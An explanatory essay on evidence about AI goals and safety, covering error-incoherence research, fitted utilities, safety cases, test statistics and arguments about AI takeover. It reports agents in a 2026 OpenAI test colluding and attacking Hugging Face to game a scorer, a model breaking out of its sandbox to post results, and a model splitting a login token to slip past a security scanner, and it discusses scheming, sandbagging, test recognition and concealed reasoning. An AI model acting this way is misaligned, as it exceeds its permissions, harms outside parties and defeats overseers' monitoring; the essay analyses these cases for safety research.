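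This is better evidence, though it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On some questions, any model may be able to argue plausibly for only one answer in a few lines, but for several in a few pages. Hägele and colleagues also raised the models' reasoning budgets, which let them think for longer. If length itself caused inconsistency, this should have made errors less consistent, but it made them slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget helps models notice and correct mistakes.

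Averaging several answers helps more. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stays the same. In the yes/no example, averaging nine runs would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. The researchers confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers. An agent can't average actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, because it can't go back and try again.

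### Larger models

Results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

Accuracy is a serious alternative explanation here, because Qwen3's performance improved fastest on the hardest questions. Suppose a small model gets a hard yes/no question right on 5% of runs and a large one on 40%. Their error-incoherence is 0.05 and 0.4, but only because the large model is right more often, so the difference isn't evidence of how stable its aims are. On easy questions, improvement could lower error-incoherence, because once a model gets nearly everything right, its remaining errors may come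 from a few questions it always gets wrong.

The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network received a position and had to output the next step. The researchers ran it for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far from the lowest point it ended up. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to act on it reliably over many steps.

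That conclusion matters for alignment because the usual fear is that a system will become competent before it has the right goal. But every example these networks saw led to the same point, so they had no rival goal to learn from the data. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, and that such a bias is very different from a tendency to pursue something else. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether competence or the right goal comes first when the training data fit several goals.

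### The dispute over what the measure means

The LessWrong critique accepts that error-incoherence rises with task length but rejects most of the conclusions drawn from this in the paper and its accompanying blog post. It says larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments on size. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. He thinks two of the three settings, the survey and the small networks, clearly support the hypothesis, while the language models give a mixed result. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and the effect of task length the most robust finding.

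A deeper objection concerns the word "incoherence". It ordinarily describes someone who works against their own goals, but the measure describes only how a system's errors vary between runs. Another member of the team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", although the paper's ICLR conference listing still uses "incoherence". The same team member also pointed out that the team had not studied whether errors within a single run are consistent with one another. An agent that persistently pursued a different wrong goal for a week on each run would have high error-incoherence but could still do a great deal of damage.

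The measure also leaves out how often a model fails. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Its squared bias has fallen from 0.25 to 0.005 and its variance from 0.25 to 0.045. The model now pursues its task far more consistently, although a larger share of its remaining error comes from variance. Several commenters thought it absurd to say that models were becoming less coherent when developers were training them to complete increasingly long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein answered that developers work to reduce the total error and don't particularly target how it divides into bias and variance. Both points can be true, so a model can have high error-incoherence and still pursue a goal very effectively.

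Whether the measure is reassuring about scheming depends on what the tests can detect. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That would be true if the tests measured the outcome it was secretly working towards. But a schemer that behaves well during tests makes only unintended mistakes, which may be as scattered as any other model's. The critique's author said in the discussion that such schemers look "incoherent" but friendly while someone is measuring them.

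One commenter makes a better case for the paper's relevance. A capable system with a wrong goal should usually recognise the best action for that goal and take it every time, much as the CoinRun agents kept running past the coin. If advanced models mostly fail in scattered ways, that is some evidence against this kind of misalignment. The inference has exceptions because the best strategy is sometimes random, and another commenter notes that a perfect player of a game such as rock-paper-scissors would count as highly incoherent. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that scattered errors have at least three causes, which call for different remedies.

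Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state of the text and the network leads to the next, and almost none of the possible dynamical systems steadily optimise a fixed objective. According to the critique, almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet language models do. Their argument has the same weakness as the counting argument for scheming, because training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison with grammar and says it supports his point that any useful property takes work to instil. His reply doesn't settle whether it takes more work to make a model pursue goals consistently than to give it good goals.

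### Choices that fit a utility function

*Utility Engineering* (2025) studies consistency differently, by testing whether a model's stated choices across many scenarios can be arranged on a single scale of value. It reports that more capable models appear to have more coherent values, which is closer to the older prediction.

The basic test looks for circular preferences, which no set of utilities can describe. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and a model that chose at random would produce choices that fit a single ranking only about once in 9.7 million attempts. A good fit is therefore very unlikely to be luck. Real choices are noisy, so statisticians often fit a formula such as

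P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where u is utility. If a model chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, this formula predicts that it will choose A over C about 88% of the time, and a researcher can check. *Utility Engineering* also examines whether models treat gambles as expected-utility theory requires.

These results don't contradict those of Hägele and colleagues, because a person can have settled preferences and still give erratic answers in a physics exam. But it is unclear what the better fit of larger models means. A small model that misreads half of the options will choose inconsistently even if its preferences are stable. As models improve, they also get better at working out what a sensible person would say, and such answers tend to be consistent. Both effects would improve the fit without giving the model a goal that it acts on. The method can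 also hide gaps in a model's preferences, because a question that allows only two answers forces a choice even where the model has no preference.

*Utility Engineering* concludes that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it as it becomes more autonomous. That would follow if the fitted utilities guided the model's actions. To test whether they do, researchers would have to give the model tasks in which it could gain or lose something it had claimed to value, and see whether the utilities predicted what it did.

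When researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected in the safety tests for *The Hot Mess of AI*, its choice switched between the two options on almost every run. They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it isn't typical. The formula above also predicts switching when a model values two options equally. The switching would be evidence against a stable scale of value if the answers depended on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. When the researchers removed the options and had models answer the safety questions freely, the answers generally varied more the longer the models had reasoned.

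A direct measure of goal-directedness would separate a model's ability from its use of that ability. A tester could measure how well the model performs each step of a task separately, then give it the whole task. If it completes each of ten independent steps 95% of the time, it should complete about 60% of whole tasks. A model that completes only 30% is losing track of the goal or giving up, whereas one that fails because the individual steps are too hard may be pursuing the goal as well as it can. This test would measure how persistently a model pursues a goal that someone has set. To find out whether it has goals of its own, a tester would have to observe what it does when its instructions leave room for choice.

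### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without permission. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them went on to join the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

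Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes in his summary of the investigation (2026) that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. They only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

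When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in, so this was not a random failure. In the terms of Hägele and colleagues, it looks like bias, although their results would lead one to expect scattered errors on such a long task. But they also warned that models may consistently pursue badly chosen goals that training has rewarded, and an agent determined to pass a test fits that description. Communication may also have made the group more consistent than its members. The agents reproduced one another's findings and handed over work when one of them was running out of time, so an individual agent's errors or early exit did less to interrupt the project.

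Within hours the agents had found a way to cheat that would have earned full marks. They didn't rely on it because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not switched on, and some broke their own runs in the process. Evidently, a group can persistently pursue an aim even when it is badly wrong about how to achieve it.

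The agents' aim is much harder to identify. They may have wanted to score well on their own tasks, satisfy scorers in general, help other agents, or carry out whatever requests reached them. Any of these aims would have led to much the same behaviour that week. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which suggests that they wanted to help. But many of them already believed that their own score was lost, so they were giving up little. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could also explain why they accepted assignments from one another.

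METR studied agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those launched, so we can't tell from this sample how common the tendency is or what the others would have done if they had found the board. The 700 attackers weren't independent cases, since they read the same messages and nearly all ran on the same model. At least one agent declined to take part because it considered the attack malicious. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warns that these readers often made mistakes and may have presented the attackers too charitably. The studied agents' reasons come from their written reasoning, which may not include everything that caused their actions.

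To identify a stable goal, investigators would have to change the circumstances and see which behaviour persisted. For instance, they could tell the agents that the scorer would accept any correct answer, or remove the score and see whether the agents still helped one another. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR wants companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind serious incidents and how training produced them. METR's own investigation didn't cover the role of training or whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. METR also couldn't run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.

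## Can a model be shown to be safe without knowing how it works?

A developer can show that a model is safe without knowing how it works if the model is too weak to do serious harm, or if people will use it under much the same conditions as its testers did. Neither condition holds for a capable agent with many different uses. For such agents, OpenAI now combines test results with outside safeguards and some assumptions about how the model reasons and learns. OpenAI had to decide how to train and release its next models even though METR could not establish what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were ultimately trying to achieve.

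### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" there means free of unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

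A safety case has a main claim, narrower claims that should together establish it, and evidence for each narrower claim. Suppose the main claim is that a coding assistant will not leak a company's passwords. The narrower claims might be that the assistant can't reach most passwords, that it doesn't repeat the ones it sees, and that a filter blocks any it does repeat. The evidence might be the network settings, a set of trials and a test of the filter. A reviewer can then challenge the evidence or point out a way passwords could leak that none of the claims covers.

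In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe into four categories. These argue that the system is unable to cause one, that outside measures are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

The argument from inability requires the least knowledge of how a model works. If a model can't write working attack code even with expert help, its goals hardly matter for that danger. But the tests have to draw out everything the model can do, and a model might do badly on purpose. The argument can't be used for a model whose developers can rule out neither a catastrophic ability nor the ability to underperform deliberately in tests. Anthropic sketched some hypothetical safety cases for such a model in 2024.

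A developer can also rely on a model's inability without realising it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on required submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, found one, and submitted the results. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. The sandbox had seemed secure partly because no model had tried hard enough to get out.

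An argument that a model is trustworthy can rest on its behaviour, its mechanism or both. A developer who understood the mechanism well enough could show what produces the good behaviour and why it will continue in new conditions. Interpretability tools can't yet support such an argument, because they miss too much of the mechanism. Using AI advisers doesn't remove the problem, since somebody first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

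### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3. For 10,000 trials, the bound is about 3 failures in 10,000 uses. The true rate may well be lower, or even zero, but a rate at the bound would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. It would take about 300 million trials without a failure to lower that figure to one. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 trials, but it would cause around 1,000 failures in 100 million uses.

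Whether 30,000 failures are acceptable depends on how serious each one is. A company could tolerate 30,000 clumsy answers but not 30,000 attacks on other people's computers.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, they have 10,000 trials, but the model may treat all the versions of a scenario alike. In that case they have effectively run 100 trials, and the bound is about 3%, or up to three million failures in 100 million uses. Long tasks make it harder to collect enough independent trials. Ten thousand week-long trials take about 190 years of agent time. A developer can run them in parallel, but they may not stay independent, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

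It also assumes the trials come from the same source as real use. Suppose one use in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never tried, and the model fails in a tenth of those cases. That adds 10,000 failures in 100 million uses, and more trials of the old kind would never reveal them. The Aligned-PAC guarantee has the same weakness.

OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that none of the company's pre-deployment tests had covered. Once, when a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. Each step could look harmless by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that test conditions will never match real use perfectly.

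### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it infers that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, use the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the model's given scenario. They report that this reasoning became more common in alignment tests, ability tests and games. Metagaming does no harm by itself, and they expect it to help with many kinds of task. But a model has to reason about oversight before it can deliberately evade it. They also warn that a model may stop writing such reasoning down as training continues.

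To see what this does to the bound, suppose that a model recognises a share r of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the other tests, and in all real use, it fails with probability q. Testers then observe failures at a rate of (1 − r) × q, so 10,000 clean trials show only that

q ≤ 0.0003 / (1 − r)

If the model recognises 90% of tests, the bound on failures in real use rises from 3 to 30 in 10,000, and 100 million uses could include 300,000 failures. If it recognises 99% of tests, the bound rises to 300 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound.

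Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the company. Part of the gap seems to come from how models interpret the tests. For example, a model that interprets a scenario as a test of hacking skill may ignore a warning in it. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehavior.

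That comparison is reassuring about the kinds of failure OpenAI could observe in both settings. It doesn't show how a model would act in a rare situation that has not yet come up in real use. OpenAI also says that more capable models detect inconsistencies in made-up data that earlier models missed, so a realistic test won't stay realistic. Even a partial understanding of how a model works could help here. If researchers can suppress the features that represent "this is a test", as Anthropic has tried to do, they lower r directly, although this may also disturb other things.

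### The case for relying on experience

Many engineers would say that this asks too much of AI developers. People have often built useful and fairly safe things before anyone could explain them. Simon and colleagues mention steam engines, which came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it, and aeroplanes, which inventors developed by trial and error with some inspiration from nature. Medicine has even closer parallels. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors relied for decades on what they had observed before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation.

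Machine learning has a similar record. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who think alignment needs theory, grant that the field reached its present abilities with almost no theory of how a network's structure determines what it does on new inputs. They also call fine-tuning and training on human feedback surprisingly effective at turning a text predictor into an assistant. Developers can build a language model that usually summarises a report when asked, without knowing which circuits produce the summary.

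Experience also lets developers correct their mistakes. After the long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model forgot its instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them. OpenAI reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. Models that improved on tests made from real incidents also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor.

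Behavioural tests have also stopped a release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on why the company withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it more often went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI could see that the model was worse without knowing which internal changes were responsible.

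Wide use can also produce far more evidence than laboratory testing. Suppose a monitor that catches half of all failures of a certain kind finds none in 100 million uses. By the same reasoning as before, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 / (0.5 × 100 million), or 6 in 100 million. This is thousands of times lower than the bound from 10,000 trials, and the evidence comes from real conditions.

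This argument is strong for models whose failures are visible, limited and reversible, and weaker where any of those conditions is missing. The figure of one half has to come from known failures, and a monitor may catch hardly any of the failures that a model tries to hide. A single failure may also be too harmful to learn from. Developers keep replacing the model, whereas aspirin stayed the same drug while doctors learned about it. Unlike a pill, a model may also be able to detect that it is being tested.

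Experience of running a model safely can be narrow, as OpenAI's record shows. On 20 July 2026, the company wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to the long-running model several weeks earlier. The statement covered one model's ordinary work inside the company. In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, which the statement did not cover.

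### Steam boilers and nuclear reactors

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that experience is no longer enough for safety when engineers push a technology far outside its normal conditions. They cite the historian Donald Cardwell's account of steam engines. As pressures and temperatures rose, people died in accidents, the British and French governments began investigating safety, and engineers needed a deeper understanding of thermodynamics to make the engines safe. They think the same happened with internal combustion engines and nuclear reactors, and that advanced AI may also push the world into conditions far from anything in the AI's training data.

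Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues credit theory with making boilers safe, but careful measurement was partly responsible. Thermodynamics explains how an engine turns heat into work, but whether a boiler bursts depends mainly on the pressure inside and the strength of the metal. In the 1820s the French Academy of Sciences had Pierre Dulong and François Arago measure the pressure of steam at high temperatures, up to about 24 atmospheres, some two decades before physicists settled the laws of thermodynamics. An inspector can also test a boiler by pumping it full of cold water to well above its working pressure and seeing whether it holds.

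But the inspector's test depends on knowing that pressure is what strains the metal, and that a boiler which holds at a high pressure will normally hold at a lower one. AI developers have no comparable single quantity to increase. A model that passes a very hard test for deception may still be dishonest in an easier situation, because it may respond to some other difference between the two.

Nuclear power supports the argument better. In a reactor, each neutron leads on average to k further neutrons. While k is below 1, a steady source of neutrons produces a total of

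1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

for each neutron it supplies. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k passes 1, the reaction grows by itself. Someone who knew nothing of this formula could add fuel, watch the neutron count settle down each time, and conclude that the next addition would be equally harmless. Someone who knows it can plot 1 divided by the count. That number falls towards zero as k approaches 1, and shows in advance roughly how much fuel will start a self-sustaining reaction. Enrico Fermi's team tracked the count in this way when it built the first reactor in 1942.

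The physicists still relied on measurement, but they knew from theory what to measure and could tell when they were approaching the dangerous point. Nobody knows of a comparable quantity for AI that approaches a limit before a model stops being controllable. The toxic persona feature is a small step in that direction for one kind of failure, because it became more active before any misbehaviour showed up in tests.

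Another objection is that nobody will ever understand large networks deeply enough, so effort would do more good in safeguards and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that interpretability has already found real structure in language models, and that larger models might be easier to interpret. They cite the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of the sun seemed less accessible than any other region of the universe, and then explained how to study it. But they concede that people may never understand models as well as safety requires. They show that theory would be valuable under extreme conditions, but not that it will arrive in time.

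### What OpenAI's arguments depend on

OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as a goal, and admits that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new complexity appears at each level of ability. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

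Two later documents fill in much of the rest. *How we measure alignment* deals with tests, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, follows a model from training to public release. Together the three documents rely on premises of several kinds:

| Premise | Evidence OpenAI seeks | What the premise rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward cheating | Reviews of training tasks and of the programs that grade them | Inspection of the data, and an assumption about what a model learns from it |
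| The model behaves as intended | Fixed tests, stress tests, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct | Observed behaviour |
| Good results aren't a reaction to being tested | Tracking of test recognition, and comparison with real use | Observed behaviour, including written reasoning |
| The sandbox will hold | Attacks on it by OpenAI's strongest models | An outside safeguard |
| Monitors will notice misconduct | Checks that they catch known kinds | An outside safeguard, and an assumption that the model's reasoning stays readable |
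| Investigators know why an earlier incident happened | Experiments on the training process | Knowledge of mechanism |

The assumption about readable reasoning is a claim about how the model works, although people can rely on it without looking inside the network. It holds only if a model has to write down a harmful plan to carry it out, and training hasn't taught it to leave the plan out. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI tries to protect this assumption by keeping automatic graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that no grader can reward the model for hiding its intentions. Baker and colleagues' experiments with penalised models support this precaution, but a model could still learn to conceal its reasoning for a less direct reason.

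According to 卜's Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, under the guidelines researchers should look for the root cause of serious incidents, either by removing a suspected cause and seeing whether the misconduct disappears or by sampling the model's behaviour again. This produces the kind of knowledge that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack lacked. Because it explains a failure after it has happened, it can more easily justify confidence that the same failure won't recur than confidence about other kinds of failure.

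The guidelines also use organised disagreement to try to make up for gaps in the evidence. A second team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and any one of the senior leaders reviewing the case can stop the training run. This should catch careless reasoning, but not errors that nobody knows enough to recognise.

*Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it uses sandboxes and monitors and keeps its models off the live internet. As a model reaches more people and systems, OpenAI gives more weight to alignment and to controls built into the product. The argument that the model is safe therefore depends more on its own good behaviour when its uses are most varied and clean tests are least useful for predicting what it will do.

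OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. Here too, the strength of the safety argument depends on why a model misbehaves. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one in ten. If these failures are independent, harm gets through in one task in a million. But if the model is good at finding holes in the sandbox and knows to hide its attempts, the sandbox might fail half the time and the monitor nine times in ten. Harm would then get through in 450 tasks in a million. A model that blunders and one that schemes can produce the same record of attempts in testing, even though the layers would be much less effective against the second.

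Thezvi thinks that carrying out all the September guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of where it was, but does not think they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Thezvi worries that the argument relies on a list of risks and so doesn't cover any risk missing from the list. Thezvi also thinks the guidelines should count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. A blocked attempt is evidence about the model, and as the numbers above show, a developer who records only the harm that got through will learn much more slowly how often the model tries.

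### Outside checks and capability limits

In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations access to parts of its work. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and has divided the question into four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims about tests and internal use concern observed behaviour, but they depend partly on the claim about detection, because the absence of known attempts would prove much less if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces. To check the claim about training, Apollo will study the training data and records, and then have to judge what a model is likely to learn from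 them, which no theory can yet predict reliably.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and plans to publish some of its findings. METR will study misconduct in a single large training run, and Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Three former OpenAI safety researchers object that such terms make it easy for the company to hide things. This is especially a problem for a safety case based on observed behaviour, because outsiders have no theory that would let them infer the missing observations.

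OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed a limit on capability itself. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross an agreed threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as abilities grow.

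To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is calculated as

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average prediction error in nats per token. An error of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens each time. The measure has the advantage that scaling laws predict it well, so a company could tell before a training run roughly where the model would land.

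It is much less certain that a given perplexity corresponds to a given level of danger. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, and all of them would start with the same perplexity, whether or not they later deceived their users.

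## What should we conclude about risk if the mechanisms are not understood?

OpenAI wants to limit capability partly because it can't be sure how a model beyond human understanding would behave. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky go further and argue that nobody should build superintelligence until a mature science of AI exists. Their critics reply that people who don't understand a system can't confidently predict that it will kill everyone. Developers and governments have to decide what to do before either side can prove its case.

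### The argument for a science of AI

Soares's argument has several premises, and one can accept some without the others:

1. An AI powerful enough to endanger the world will act as if it cares about outcomes, because people want systems that can bring about specific results, such as a cure for cancer, over long periods.
2. Training won't make it care about what its developers intended. It will care about things that happened to go with reward in training, much as evolution selected people for reproduction and they came to love ice cream.
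3. An AI that can actually seize power is in a situation that no test can fully reproduce.
4. If it does seize power, people can't undo the result and try again.
5. Only a theory of how the AI thinks could show in advance what it would do in that situation, and no such theory exists.

Soares compares testing an AI to making Bob mock dictator of a town to see whether he can be trusted with a country. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople can still throw him out. The trial would be more informative if we understood Bob's mind well enough to know how he would think once he commanded an army.

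Even a very successful theory can fail in new conditions. Soares's example is Newton's mechanics, which leaves out a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is an object's speed and c the speed of light. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the sun, this factor differs from 1 by about five parts in a billion, so astronomers saw only small hints of the error. At 90% of the speed of light, the factor is about 2.3.

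The two premises about goals are predictions about future systems, and the evidence on both is mixed. The premise that people couldn't undo a takeover is hard to dispute. But the argument also depends on people not learning enough from smaller failures beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face was one such failure, and it gave investigators plenty to study. How much people can learn from smaller failures depends on how closely the systems involved resemble one that could take over.

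Soares also thinks that a science of AI would be dangerous to develop, because researchers who understood a model would probably see how to make it more capable before they saw how to align it. He therefore prefers stopping altogether to pausing for alignment research. Yet he denies that alignment is extraordinarily hard in purely technical terms. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he attributes much of his pessimism to how few people work on the 	central parts of the problem. The case for danger does not require that a science of AI be possible. Yudkowsky and Soares note in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that a superintelligence could kill people who would never have been able to understand it.

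### Alchemy and a submersible

In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment research today with alchemy. They imagine alchemists in the year 1100 with half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold. Having several plans would not have helped, because nobody knew enough chemistry or physics for any of them to work. They see the same weakness in AI companies' plans to measure problems as they arise or to have AI systems solve them.

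Their example of measurement without understanding is the Titan, a submersible in which OceanGate took customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Sensors monitored its carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. The Titan made a few more deep dives, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

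However, OceanGate's own director of marine operations warned in 2018 that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. Outside experts also wrote to the company, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that experts had guessed the technical problems in advance. The story is therefore as much an example of a company ignoring available knowledge as of the danger of lacking it.

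When Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to alchemy, they assume that it resembles turning lead into gold, which no chemical process can do. But alchemists did learn to distil alcohol and make strong acids without a correct theory. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that doctors who believed in the four humours had no chance of treating rabies. Yet Louis Pasteur vaccinated a boy against rabies in 1885, before anyone knew what a virus was. He had first tested the vaccine on dogs, which also get rabies. Partial knowledge was enough because he had good test cases, so the risk from AI depends heavily on whether alignment researchers can find equally good ones.

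### Gaps in the case for catastrophe

If we don't understand how training produces goals, we cannot be sure that it will produce deadly ones. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) divides the argument for catastrophe into three steps: superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be terrible for people, and systems with such goals will take control. She finds gaps in each step.

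An AI can promote a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge set of fixed reflexes, and sees no reason why it would look for strange new ways to keep the house tidy. Even if incoherence is enough of a disadvantage to push AI systems towards consistency, nobody knows how consistent they would have to be to cause a disaster.

An AI's values may not have to match ours exactly, since people's values also differ. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so that leaving out one part, such as boredom, could lead to a future that repeats the same pleasant moment forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Her comparison shows that networks can learn complicated human patterns in detail, but not that they will act on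 human values, because a model can describe those values perfectly while pursuing something else.

Taking over the world also has to be worth the trouble for an AI. Grace writes that she would like some romance in her life, but that trying to conquer the universe would be a poor way to find it. Conquest may be easier for an AI, but how much easier is what she calls a "quantitative empirical question". She adds that much the same argument would predict that large corporations will destroy the world. If corporations are safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever enough, the argument about AI needs that difference as a premise.

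Grace suggested that customers might mostly want tools that don't pursue goals, but this is less plausible now that developers sell agents for long tasks. It is still unclear how strong the pressures are and how closely values must match. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could show that disaster is overwhelmingly likely. Kraus (2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a review titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

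Modest uncertainty about each step of an argument compounds into great uncertainty about the whole. If each of Grace's three steps has a probability between 22% and 67%, given the steps before it, the probability that all three hold is between about 1% and 30%. This range does not include the risk of disaster by other routes.

### What well-behaved models show

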